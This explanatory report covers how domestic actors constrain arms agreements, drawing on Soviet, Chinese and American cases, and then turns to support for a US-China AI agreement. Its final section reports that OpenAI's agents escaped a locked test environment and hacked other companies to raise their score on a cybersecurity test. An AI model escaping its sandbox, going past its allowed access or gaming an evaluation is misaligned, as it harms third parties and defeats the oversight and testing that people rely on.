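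| Security services | Helping rivals plot against the leader, or failing to warn him | The KGB in Nikita Khrushchev's fall, 1964 |
| Party elites | Removing the leader | The Soviet Central Committee, 1964 |
| Weapons industries | Defending projects already under way | Soviet missile builders in the 1970s |
| Nationalist publics | Protests that may turn against the government | China, 1999 |

Roesch, in *The Six-Party Talks*, treats every government as the agent of a domestic "principal," whose identity varies between countries and over time. If a government would accept a foreign offer but its principal would not, the government tries to get around the principal, and if that fails, the result is involuntary defection. Roesch applies this to American and North Korean policy on the North's nuclear weapons from 1994 to 2008, and finds that changes in the principals, or in what they would accept,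 were crucial to the fate of several agreements. North Korea's principal is hard to identify independently, however. If a researcher infers what the principal wanted from what the government did, the theory will seem to fit any outcome.

### The Soviet military and SALT

The Soviet system concentrated foreign policy in the Politburo and the offices of the party's Central Committee. But Checkel (1999) writes in *Institutional Dynamics in Collapsing Empires* that the Ministry of Defense had a very important role in security policy and saw world politics mainly as a zero-sum contest.

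Snyder (1988) describes the dominant Soviet strategy under Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev as "offensive detente." It was meant to satisfy the military and its industries, militants in the party, and the intelligentsia all at once. Brezhnev believed that a stronger military position would also strengthen the Soviet Union's political position in the world. He could therefore pursue the SALT talks and a missile buildup together, as long as the talks did not stop the buildup.

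The Soviet military defended its interests partly by controlling information. During the first SALT talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov asked an American delegate not to discuss details of Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians. The negotiators worked largely from American figures for both sides' forces. Soviet diplomats who did not know what weapons their country had could not easily suggest giving any of them up.

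Weapons projects also limited what Moscow would sign. In 1972, the Americans wanted the Interim Agreement to define a "heavy" missile, so that the Soviet Union could not replace its light missiles with much larger ones. Soviet negotiators refused. Their country was developing such a replacement, the SS-19, and began to deploy it in the mid-1970s. The agreement thus left room for the Soviet military's new missile, much as Nixon had won over the Joint Chiefs by promising them new weapons that it didn't cover. But the refusal doesn't prove that generals or manufacturers overruled Brezhnev, since he may have wanted the missile as much as they did.

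### Can party elites punish a leader?

Fearon thought audience costs favored democracies, but the political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that many autocrats face similar penalties from elites instead of voters. In her account, this happens only if elites can act together against the leader, they think worse of a leader who makes a threat and backs down than of one who never made it, and foreigners can see that the leader could fall.

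Officials have trouble acting together because nobody wants to be the only one to join a plot. Suppose an official would gain 10 points if a plot succeeded and lose 50 if it failed. The official joins only if the chance of success is above 83 percent. If the leader does not control the secret police and the official would lose only 5 points, a chance above 33 percent is enough.

The men who removed Khrushchev in 1964 waited until they had the support of the KGB and majorities in the party's leading bodies. Almost all top officials kept their jobs afterward, so they had little to fear from a change of leader. By contrast, North Korea's Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo. Weeks calls regimes like his personalist, meaning the leader personally controls appointments and the security forces.

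She tested the argument on military disputes between 1946 and 1999 by measuring whether the target of a threat or an attack responded with military action. If targets expect a leader to suffer serious consequences for backing down, they should resist less often. The estimates below account for differences in power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Government that started the dispute | Estimated chance that the target resisted |
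|---|---|
| Stable democracy, single-party state or monarchy run by a ruling family | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

Single-party states did about as well as democracies, while personalist regimes met resistance far more often. The figure for military regimes is too imprecise to distinguish them from democracies.

Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser questioned this measure in 2012, arguing that many of the disputes in such data involved no coercive threat, so a target's failure to respond is weak evidence that it believed one. When they examined explicit demands instead, they found no democratic advantage. This finding agrees with part of Weeks's conclusion, but their objection to the data weakens the evidence for her ranking of autocracies.

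*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) notes that researchers had used regime type as a stand-in for audience costs instead of measuring the costs separately. It estimates them and finds that a free press, the rules for appointing or removing leaders, and historical rivalries also matter. Weeks had thought a free press unnecessary, because insiders would know about a leader's retreat anyway.

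Her results concern military threats. A party leadership that could remove a leader for a humiliating retreat could presumably also remove one for a treaty it considered a sellout, but nobody in this debate has tested that.

### When Beijing lets people protest

In June 1987, Deng Xiaoping warned visiting Japanese ministers that young Chinese were angry with Japan. If new problems arose, he said, "It will become impossible to control them." Two years later he ordered the army to crush far larger protests against his own government. Weiss (2008) begins *Powerful Patriots* with this puzzle. China tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985 and 2005 but banned them in 1990 and 1996, and it allowed anti-American protests in 1999 but suppressed them in 2001.

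Weiss argues that Beijing uses its decisions to allow or stop anti-foreign protests as a bargaining tool. Allowing a protest is risky because people who gather to denounce a foreign country may discover that they share grievances against their own government, and a large protest is harder to stop than a small one. Suppose a protest carries a one-in-five chance that the leaders lose power, which they value at 100 points. Allowing it then means an expected loss of 20 points. A government that would lose 30 points by giving in to the foreign country may accept that risk, while one that would lose only 10 will send the police. Once crowds have formed, a concession may also anger them, which makes it harder for the government to back down.

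Other explanations account for some protests but don't easily explain the bans. If protests happen because the government can't prevent them, it should not be able to detain activists the night before. If protests help the government by distracting people from problems at home, it has little reason to forbid them. Rivalry between factions may explain why the government allows some protests, but factions always compete, so rivalry doesn't explain when it allows them.

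The embassy crisis of 1999 shows how the signal can work. On the night of May 7, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing a targeting error, but many Chinese did not believe it. Crowds besieged the American embassy in Beijing for days, throwing stones and trapping Ambassador James Sasser inside. In Chengdu, protesters set fire to the American consul's residence.

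The authorities provided buses for students. On May 9, Vice President Hu Jintao went on television to support lawful protests and warn against excesses. China suspended talks with the United States on human rights and arms control. President Bill Clinton apologized repeatedly, and Chinese television broadcast an apology on May 11, as the government was ending the demonstrations. The United States later paid $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for the damage to the embassy.

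Two years later, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. This time Chinese authorities prevented protests. China held the 24 Americans for 11 days and released them after Washington sent a letter saying it was "very sorry." *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (Weiss 2013) compares the two crises and finds that Beijing's handling of protesters influenced what American officials believed about its resolve.

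It is harder to show that the 1999 protests won concessions. The United States had bombed an embassy by mistake and had good reason to apologize and pay even without protests. The buses also made the anger look staged. Weiss's theory can accommodate this, because a government may lose control even of a protest it helped start. *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs* (Krosin and Shaver 2024) makes the same assumption in a formal model, where larger protests are more likely to turn against the regime. But the signal works only if foreigners believe the protests could threaten the regime. They must also prefer the current leaders to whoever might replace them, or they will have no reason to help those leaders by making concessions.

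Chinese leaders can also talk tough to please nationalists and still compromise with little risk, as long as they keep their language vague. Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019). Respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague threats that came to nothing.

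In *Gripped by Fear*, Stevens (2025) describes patriotic internet users who criticize the government for not being tough enough abroad but don't reject the political system as a whole. The government helped create this constraint on itself by encouraging the feelings behind the criticism.

### The paradox of state strength

A centralized state can be hard to persuade but quick to act. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) studied scientists and other disarmament advocates who worked across borders to influence Soviet policy. They had considerable success in the 1980s on nuclear testing and missile defense. As the political system opened up after 1989, they could promote their ideas more freely but had less success in getting them carried out.

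In the Soviet Union, even attending a conference could require approval from the party leadership. In January 1960, the head of the Soviet Academy of Sciences asked the Central Committee to let a delegation go to Geneva for a meeting of Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned about nuclear weapons. The party's Secretariat considered the request four weeks later. Most ideas had little chance of getting through this system, but if the general secretary heard an idea and agreed with it, it could become policy without the Senate vote that a treaty needs in the United States.

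In July 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would unilaterally stop nuclear testing. In *Unarmed Forces*, a review of Evangelista's later book, Abrams (2001) credits scientists and international groups with part of this decision and says it did not originate in the defense and foreign ministries. Checkel says Gorbachev generally bypassed the powerful institutions that opposed change by using press campaigns, getting help from academics and appointing allies.

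Checkel found the reverse pattern in the new Russia. Young researchers marveled at their access to officials, but their proposals now competed with many others, and parliament demanded a say. The Russian parliament did not approve the START II treaty, signed in January 1993, until April 2000. In *Transnational relations, domestic structures, and security policy in the USSR and Russia*, Evangelista quotes Gorbachev's foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, who came to see that orders from above work only where shared interests or "bonds of obedience and fear" connect people to the center.

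In moving so quickly, Gorbachev and Shevardnadze did little to build their new approach into the Foreign Ministry, and after 1991 it became one of several competing doctrines. The scientists' influence is also open to dispute. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) complain that scholars have produced dozens of accounts of how ideas changed Soviet policy but only a few of how economic constraints did. A leader who needed to save money might have welcomed arms control without the scientists, although that would not explain why he chose a test moratorium in particular.

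### Why outsiders struggle to check the excuse

Soviet institutions disagreed about Reagan's planned missile defenses, and Soviet negotiating positions came out of complicated bargaining among them. The CIA's *Analyzing Soviet Politics and Foreign Policy* recounts some 45 years of trying to explain Soviet behavior, but Podvig (2013) notes that it was long unclear why Soviet leaders had paid so much attention to the American program, or how they came to drop their objections. The bargaining became clear only later, from documents such as the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defense industry.

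Weeks's argument requires a foreign government to know only that elites could remove the leader, which reports of purges and rivalries may reveal. To judge whether hardliners would reject a particular treaty, the government needs to know much more, because it must also know what they think of the terms. A well-informed observer in 1972 could have known that the Politburo was able to dismiss Brezhnev without knowing what limit on missile size it would accept.

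An autocrat's claim that hardliners will reject a deal is therefore weak evidence on its own. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the hardliners are strict. Signs of dissent, such as a general's critical article, appear 60 percent of the time when they are strict and 20 percent when they are not. Seeing such a sign should raise the rival's estimate to 67 percent (0.24 out of 0.36). In the earlier example of a single final offer, that would be enough for X to cut its demand from 70 points to 50.

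But an autocrat who controls the press can have a general complain in print. If such articles appear just as often when the hardliners are lenient, the estimate stays at 40 percent and X still demands 70. A leader who really is constrained could prove it more convincingly by letting his opponents organize openly, but that would also make it easier for them to remove him.

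## Does a leader who is secure at home have more room to make agreements?

A leader who faces little opposition at home can make concessions that a weaker leader could not, but can't use domestic opposition as an excuse for refusing them. Putnam argues that a chief negotiator with high standing at home can win ratification more easily because supporters will accept a deal on trust. In his example from American labor relations, some members of the United Auto Workers said they neither understood nor agreed with the profit-sharing idea of their leader, Walter Reuther, but "if the Red Head wants it, I will go along."

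Putnam adds two qualifications. A leader with a freer hand may get worse terms, by the logic of the Schelling conjecture. A leader who is more hard-line than the public can also use popularity to resist an agreement the public would accept.

Suppose two governments are dividing 100 points, and they settle halfway between the least that one country will accept and the most that its rival will give. The first country's leader faces powerful opponents at home who insist on at least 45 points for their country. If the leader brings them under control, they will accept 30. The leader also has a personal minimum, and a deal must meet both minimums.

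| Points the country gets | Rival will give up to 55 | Rival will give up to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing leader (minimum 35), strong opponents | 50 | No deal |
| Willing leader (minimum 35), weak opponents | 45 | 37.5 |
| Hard-line leader (minimum 60), strong or weak opponents | No deal | No deal |

The willing leader can reach a deal with the tougher rival if he controls his opponents at home, but with that control the country gets 5 fewer points against the more generous rival. Control makes no difference to the hardliner, who would refuse every deal on offer.

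Insecurity at home can also produce agreements, because a hardliner might sign if refusing put their job at risk. Suppose the public would accept 45 points, and rejecting such a deal would hurt the hardliner politically as much as losing 20 points. The hardliner would then accept anything above 40, and the country could get 50 from the more generous rival. Putnam notes that a foreign government gains leverage over a leader in this position, and thinks that American discontent over the Vietnam War affected the agreement reached in Paris.

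### Popularity, tenure and control

A leader has a consolidated domestic position when they are secure in office and control the actors who could block a policy. Popularity can help with both, but a leader can have popularity, security in office or control over these actors without the other two.

Popularity makes voters and legislators more willing to trust the leader's judgment. Putnam thinks negotiators should therefore normally want their foreign counterparts to be popular, and should help them look good at home. A leader with secure tenure can survive the anger that a concession causes. Secure tenure also makes the leader's promises more valuable, because the other government can expect to deal with the same person for years. The most direct advantage is control over the people who could block an agreement, which may come from a disciplined majority in parliament or from the power to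 dismiss generals.

A popular president may still face a hostile Senate, and a dictator may control every important appointment despite being widely disliked. An American president in a second term doesn't have to worry about reelection but may have little influence over senators who will still be in office after the president leaves.

A leader's control at home also varies with the issue. Putnam cites an analysis of the 1978 talks on the neutron bomb, a nuclear weapon that the United States considered deploying in West Germany. According to the analysis, a Christian Democratic government might have been able to ask for the weapon, but a Social Democratic one would have found this nearly impossible because of its own supporters.

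### Brezhnev and the Moscow summit

Leonid Brezhnev had led the Soviet Communist Party since 1964, but in 1972 he still needed the support of other members of the Politburo, its top decision-making body. His most outspoken critic there was Petro Shelest, the party chief in Ukraine. At the party congress in the spring of 1971, Brezhnev got a protégé, the Ukrainian premier Vladimir Shcherbitsky, made a full member of the Politburo. That October, the Soviet and American governments announced that Richard Nixon would visit Moscow. In early November, according to the CIA, Shelest warned against "conciliation" with the West.

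In May 1972, events abroad threatened Brezhnev's policy. On May 8, two weeks before he was due in Moscow for a summit, Nixon announced that he was mining the harbors of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The West German parliament was also about to vote on treaties that accepted Europe's postwar borders, and Brezhnev had staked even more prestige on these treaties than on the summit.

The CIA's *Kremlin Politics* (1972) concludes that Brezhnev probably decided around May 15 to go ahead with the summit. The West Germans approved the treaties on May 17. Two days later the party's Central Committee endorsed Brezhnev's foreign policy, after a debate in which his supporters gave most of the speeches. On May 21, Moscow announced that Shelest would become a deputy premier, a far less important job, and within four days Shcherbitsky had replaced him in Ukraine. Brezhnev and Nixon signed the SALT I agreements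 on May 26.

Brezhnev had therefore weakened his main critic before he signed, but diplomacy had helped him do it. The CIA thought the German vote meant that the best moment for an all-out challenge to him had passed. Kissinger (1972), in *Moscow Politics and Brezhnev’s Position*, told Nixon that Brezhnev "seems stronger than ever" and almost certainly saw their meetings as a further boost. Time's *What Nixon Brings Home from Moscow* also expected the summit to strengthen him against the hardliners.

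Brezhnev might well have signed the agreements without demoting Shelest, though the demotion probably made them safer for him politically. The Central Committee had already set the course for the summit in November 1971, and the CIA thought he called the May meeting mainly to protect himself.

After his victory, Brezhnev still faced people who could block a deal. He had won in alliance with Defense Minister Andrei Grechko, who spoke for the conservative military, and Mikhail Suslov, the party's senior ideologist. The CIA judged that he was probably obligated to both. Kissinger told Nixon that an intercepted message suggested Brezhnev had used Grechko to justify his military policies, including SALT. A leader who needs the defense minister's help to defend an arms agreement can't easily sign one the minister opposes. This fits the terms of SALT I, which allowed for the Soviet military's new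 missile.

Brezhnev kept strengthening his position after the summit. A later American memo, released by the CIA, identified four Politburo members he had downgraded who could form the core of a coalition against him. In April 1973 he removed two of them, Shelest and Gennady Voronov, and brought in the foreign minister, the head of the KGB and Grechko as full members.

Brezhnev also wanted the agreements. The 1972 diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a Central Committee official, shows Brezhnev preparing seriously for Nixon's visit. His control over the Politburo can explain how he overcame Shelest's objections, but not why he disagreed with them.

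### Gorbachev and his generals

Mikhail Gorbachev had more control over the military than Brezhnev had, and he made much larger concessions. On May 28, 1987, Mathias Rust, a 19-year-old West German, flew a small Cessna through Soviet air defenses and landed beside the Kremlin. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov with General Dmitry Yazov. Six months later he and Ronald Reagan signed the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF). Gorbachev had made most of his concessions before Rust's flight, so the flight does not explain them.

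| Date | Change at home | Step in arms control |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Gorbachev ousts Grigory Romanov, the party secretary for defense industry, and installs an ally as foreign minister | – |
| August–September 1985 | – | He stops nuclear tests and offers to halve long-range forces |
| October 1986 | – | He accepts a worldwide limit of 100 INF warheads at the Reykjavik summit |
| February–April 1987 | – | He stops insisting on limits to American missile defenses as part of an INF deal, and offers to include shorter-range missiles |
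| May–June 1987 | He replaces Sokolov and adds three full members to the Politburo | – |
| Summer 1987 | – | He agrees to eliminate both classes of missile worldwide |
| December 1987 | – | He signs the INF Treaty |
| September–October 1988 | He removes Andrei Gromyko from the Politburo and becomes head of state | – |
| December 1988 | – | He announces a cut of 500,000 troops |

Gorbachev had been asserting control over the military since he took office in March 1985. The CIA's *Gorbachev and the Military* (1987) reports that he kept senior officers away from his predecessor's funeral and never gave Sokolov a vote in the Politburo. In July 1985 he reportedly told commanders in Minsk that the party ran the army and that the military budget would not grow for five years. He had also brought in civilian advisers on arms control, a subject on which the military had held nearly all the expertise.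 More than a third of the top military leadership had been replaced before Rust took off.

The generals could still slow Gorbachev down. The CIA had a reliable report that opposition from the General Staff delayed the INF proposal he announced on February 28, 1987. In the announcement he mentioned that he chaired the Defense Council, the main body for military policy, a role Soviet leaders rarely acknowledged in public. So even before Rust's flight, he had enough control over the military to make a major concession that many officers disliked.

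The change of defense minister probably helped Gorbachev finish the treaty, because the new minister, Yazov, had been the most junior of 14 deputy ministers and owed the job entirely to him. The shake-up may not have depended on Rust, though. Time's *Kremlin Prop Wash* reported speculation that Gorbachev had shrewdly used the incident to gain power, but the Los Angeles Times' *Politburo Shake-up, Policy Moves Bolster Gorbachev* noted that Sokolov, the minister Yazov replaced, was 75 and had apparently been due to retire anyway.

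The Soviet military also had its own reasons to accept the INF Treaty. According to the National Security Archive (2019), the military supported removing the American missiles that could reach Soviet targets within minutes, though many officers opposed giving up shorter-range Soviet weapons. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range and 957 shorter-range missiles, while the United States destroyed 677 and 169. In an interview published by the Gorbachev Foundation (2012), Gorbachev said the entire leadership had come to see deploying Soviet missiles in Europe as a mistake, because the United States had deployed its own in response.

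The CIA saw less unity in 1987, when it reported that Gromyko and two other senior Politburo members appeared to think Gorbachev too optimistic about restraining American weapons through arms control. It also thought he was more vulnerable among the generals' political superiors in the Politburo than among the generals themselves, and most Politburo members did not owe him their positions. Gorbachev had a motive in 2012 to say that a controversial policy had unanimous support. But the CIA relied heavily on secondhand reports, and some Soviet officials who spoke about cutting defense spending wanted the Americans to hear them.

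The troop cuts of December 1988 are a better example of a leader consolidating power first. Gorbachev announced them at the United Nations two months after pushing Gromyko into retirement and reducing the influence of Yegor Ligachev, another skeptic. The CIA had suggested in 1987 that Yazov's appointment might remove a major obstacle to cutting troops. The cuts were also unilateral, so Gorbachev could not tell his generals that the Americans were giving up as much in return.

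Gorbachev's control of the military remained incomplete. *Changes in the Soviet Military Leadership Since 1987* (Zamascikov, 1990) reported that the political leadership was still dissatisfied with the slow pace of military reform. Appointing Yazov as defense minister had given Gorbachev more room to make agreements for a few years, but Yazov, whom the CIA had called a "politically compliant client," joined the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

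Diplomacy also affected Gorbachev's position at home. The CIA thought progress in arms talks could help him answer critics who wanted to match American military spending, and that he might have to retreat if he had no results by 1990. But he wanted agreements before he had gained most of his power. By 1985 he already wanted to shift resources from weapons to civilian industry, and he needed better relations with the West to do so safely.

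### When insecurity leads to compromise

An insecure government may compromise abroad to deal with enemies at home. In *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), the political scientist Taylor Fravel examines China's 23 territorial disputes since 1949. China offered to compromise in 17 and settled 15 of those, often accepting less than half of the disputed land.

| Type of dispute | Number | China offered a compromise |
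|---|---|---|
| Land borders, mostly in regions with large ethnic minorities | 16 | 16 |
| Offshore islands | 4 | 1 |
| Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan | 3 | 0 |

Fravel argues that rebellions and political crises gave China's leaders more to lose by maintaining old border claims. A neighbor can shelter rebels or seal the border against them. After the 1959 uprising in Tibet, China needed its neighbors' cooperation there. In 1960 it settled its border with Nepal and took only 6 percent of the disputed land. It also offered to settle for 26 percent of the land it disputed with India, but that dispute continued. Fravel links other compromises to the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the crisis after the Tiananmen protests of 1989, and separatist violence in Xinjiang.

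The figure of 17 out of 23 doesn't prove his argument. China compromised at some point in every land border dispute, so the type of land predicts whether it compromised, and insecurity has to explain when. The timing fits well in 1960, but some of the later cases may have another explanation. China began talks with Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in 1992, just after the Soviet collapse made them independent. They would have needed to discuss their borders with China even if Xinjiang had been quiet.

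Fravel's findings are also more compatible with the consolidation thesis than they first appear. He studies threats to the regime, such as a revolt in a distant province, whereas consolidation concerns a leader's control over people who could block a policy. Fear of losing Tibet gave China's leaders a reason to compromise, and their authority over the party and army allowed them to give up land claims. A government that feared its own generals as much as the rebels might have had the same reason to compromise but been unable to act on it.

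A leader's weakness at home can also win concessions from the other side. In the 1954 talks over Trieste, a port that both Italy and Yugoslavia claimed, the Italian government warned that it might lose the next election unless it got something. The British negotiator recalled that this argument "almost always took a trick," according to Putnam. This argument works only if the other governments would rather deal with the current leader than with a likely successor.

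### Reagan after Iran–Contra

Ronald Reagan completed his most important arms treaty after a scandal had badly weakened him. In November 1986, Americans learned that his administration had secretly sold weapons to Iran, and then that officials had used some of the money to support the Contra rebels in Nicaragua. His Gallup approval rating fell from 63 percent in late October to 47 percent in early December. Republicans had also just lost their Senate majority. Putnam writes that America's negotiating partners have reason to worry whenever a president is weak at home, yet Reagan signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and easily won the Senate's approval.

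Reagan had wanted this treaty since well before the scandal, though the scandal may have made him more eager for a success. He proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, and he discussed much deeper cuts with Gorbachev at Reykjavik a month before the scandal broke. The deal became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting on limits to American missile defenses. That change explains the timing better than anything that happened in Washington.

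Reagan lost control over much of his program when Republicans lost the Senate, but this probably made little difference to the treaty. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, so even a weakened president could defend its terms. The new Democratic majority in the Senate was hostile to him on many issues but generally favored arms control. His likely opponents on the treaty were hawks in his own party, and his long record of anticommunism made it hard for them to call him soft on communism.

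Reagan could not run for a third term, so he had no reason to act like the hawkish president in Melnick and Smith's model, who refuses a good deal because signing it would hurt his chances of reelection. But every second-term president since the 1950s has also been barred from running again, and most did not conclude a treaty like this one.

### Do secure leaders cooperate more?

Large statistical studies have mostly examined conflict, not treaties. In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans used data on 1,505 leaders from 162 countries between 1919 and 1992 to test whether leaders start international crises to distract from trouble at home. Because a crisis can also affect a leader's hold on office, they estimated both effects together.

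Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders at low risk of losing office were roughly three times as likely to start a crisis as leaders at high risk, the opposite of what the theory of distraction predicts. The average leader had about a 1 percent chance of starting a crisis in any given year. Democratic leaders started fewer crises than autocrats, but this difference disappeared once Chiozza and Goemans accounted for democratic leaders' greater risk of losing office.

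Other research is mixed. *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) argues that democratic leaders usually avoid disputes but may gamble on one when they are in unusual danger of removal. Disputes between rivals from 1918 to 2007 escalated more often when a democracy had just replaced its leader with someone from another party, according to a study described by Binghamton University. The proposed explanation is that rivals test new leaders, who then act tough to avoid looking weak. By this reasoning, an experienced leader has more room to be flexible.

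Some direct evidence on compromise comes from Chiozza and Choi (2003), who studied territorial disputes between 1950 and 1990 in *Guess Who Did What*. They found that leaders' time in office and reputation were associated with choosing peaceful settlement. They suggest that leaders can use a reputation built up in earlier conflicts to make a major change of policy, much as Nixon did with China. But time in office is an imperfect measure of security, since a leader can serve for many years and still be about to lose power. Fravel notes that Paul Huth and Todd Allee measured the political security of autocrats in territorial disputes more directly and found no strong effect.

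If security at home lets leaders do what they already want, we should expect its average effect on agreements to be weak when, for example, half of all leaders want an agreement with a rival and half do not.

| Chance of signing an agreement | Leader wants one | Leader does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure leader | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Secure leader | 50% | 5% | 27.5% |

In an invented example, security in office raises the chance of an agreement by 20 percentage points for leaders who want one and lowers it by 15 points for those who do not. If the two groups are equal in size, a study that compared only the averages would find an increase of 2.5 points. The example fits the earlier finding that hawks and doves differed more in how often they started crises when they were secure in office. To test whether the effect of security depends on what leaders want, researchers would need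 to measure what leaders wanted before they gained control, rather than infer it from what they did afterward.

### Wilson's veto

Woodrow Wilson's conduct in 1919 and 1920 shows how a leader can use strength at home to prevent an agreement. Much of the public wanted the Versailles Treaty, and his term ran until March 1921. But Republicans had won the Senate in 1918, and many of them insisted on reservations to the treaty. In September 1919, Wilson toured the country to rally voters behind it. Putnam sees the tour as an attempt to secure ratification by bringing more people into the fight. The tour failed, and Wilson suffered a severe stroke soon after he cut it short.

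The Senate held its last vote on the Treaty of Versailles on March 19, 1920. Forty-nine senators supported the treaty with reservations and 35 opposed it, which left it seven votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Wilson had urged Democrats to reject this version, and 23 of the 35 opponents were Democrats. The treaty would have passed if seven of them had voted yes instead. Wilson couldn't get the version he wanted through the Senate, but he had enough influence over his own party to block one that could have passed.

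Knowing that a leader has consolidated power can therefore help us predict what they will do only if we also know what they want. A secure leader who wants an agreement should be able to accept more difficult terms and make fewer concessions at home to win support, while one who does not want an agreement can hold out for longer. Even if we knew that Xi or Trump was secure at home, we would not know whether either wants to limit AI.

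A leader's behavior before gaining control may be a better guide to whether they want an agreement. Gorbachev offered deep cuts in 1985, when many of Brezhnev's generals were still in place, and Reagan sought to eliminate INF missiles years before a Soviet leader would agree. A proposal that carries political risk is better evidence that a leader wants an agreement than the same proposal from a leader with nothing to lose. But a leader may also make concessions to get through a crisis at home, as Fravel's cases suggest. The other government then has to judge whether the leader will still want the agreement when the crisis is over.

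## Who at home could carry or block an AI agreement?

A missile treaty limits weapons owned by the governments that sign it. An AI agreement would mostly limit private companies, which build the most capable systems and sell access to them. It would also affect chipmakers, start-ups, investors, businesses that use AI, and the armed forces, so many more people at home would have a reason to support or fight it.

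### Public opinion in the two countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology firms in charge, and set rules either nationally or internationally. Lundgren and Tallberg varied these features at random to estimate how much each one changed the chance that people would choose a proposal. The table gives the effects in percentage points, with parentheses around those too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

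| Country | Safety instead of innovation | Governments instead of firms | International instead of national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | +12.5 | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| United States | +16.8 | +2.8 | (+0.4) |
| China | (+1.3) | +10.5 | −4.0 |
| United Kingdom | +22.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | +21.0 | +5.7 | +4.2 |
| South Africa | +14.2 | (−3.0) | +7.0 |
| Brazil | +9.3 | −2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | (+3.0) | (+1.6) | +5.4 |

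The United States and China were the only countries surveyed where people did not prefer international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, even for warfare, where support for international rules was strongest in most other countries.

This is less discouraging for an agreement than it looks, because respondents compared one kind of regulation with another, not a deal with no deal. Across the whole sample, even the less popular options got average ratings above the middle of the scale. The estimates also imply that a proposal for international safety rules made by governments would beat a randomly chosen alternative about 60 percent of the time in the United States and 54 percent in China. The survey described international rules as ones that many countries agree on, so people who preferred national rules might still accept a deal between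 the United States and China.

The difference over safety may matter more. An American president who accepted slower progress for safety would be doing what most Americans say they want. Chinese leaders could not count on the same support, since their public barely favored safety over innovation.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses of AI. These ranged from analyzing satellite images to running a defense system that finds and destroys enemy units without human involvement. The autonomous system had the least support in every country, but its average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain.

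On a seven-point scale, support for military AI rose by 0.45 points for each extra point of belief in AI's benefits and by 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. It also rose by 0.10 for each extra point of perceived risk, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. One explanation they offer is that people who fear AI's power don't want their own military to be without it. If that is right, warnings about AI could make it harder to win support for military limits unless the rival visibly accepts them too.

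People who object on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions supported the autonomous weapon less than others did, but their support for military AI as a whole was nearly the same. A ban on weapons that kill without human control would therefore be easier to defend at home than a broad limit on military AI.

### Did AI matter in the midterms?

These surveys measure support but not salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A respondent who has to choose between two proposals will choose one even if she has never thought about the subject. Most Americans also favored New START, though few knew what it was.

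Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January (Parekh 2026, *AI*). Their win doesn't show that AI moved many votes, because midterm elections usually go against the president's party. Campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated ads, about 90 percent of which came from groups affiliated with Republicans, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (Nieman Lab, November 2026). But an ad made with AI can be about taxes or crime, so these figures don't measure how much voters cared about regulating the technology.

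Data centers may be the AI policy issue most likely to change votes. According to *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), the push for a moratorium on building them was "going mainstream" among Democrats in July. People can notice a data center where they live, as they could fallout in the early 1960s. But someone who dislikes a nearby data center may have no opinion about a deal with China, and might be satisfied if the company built it in another state.

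The people who follow the issue most closely may be less cautious about AI than the public. In an exploratory analysis, Lundgren and Tallberg compared well-paid professionals and managers who had higher education with people who had none of those advantages. The first group's preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker. Most legislators and their advisers come from that group.

### The companies and their employees

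On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. He later said that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities.

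A week after the announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier." More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*), but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, likewise said that pacing might become necessary "at some point in the future."

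Axios compares AI companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses customers and investors to the others. A company that would fight a limit on itself might therefore welcome one that also binds its competitors, including those in China. Missile manufacturers didn't have this reason to support nuclear treaties, because they weren't competing with Soviet factories for customers.

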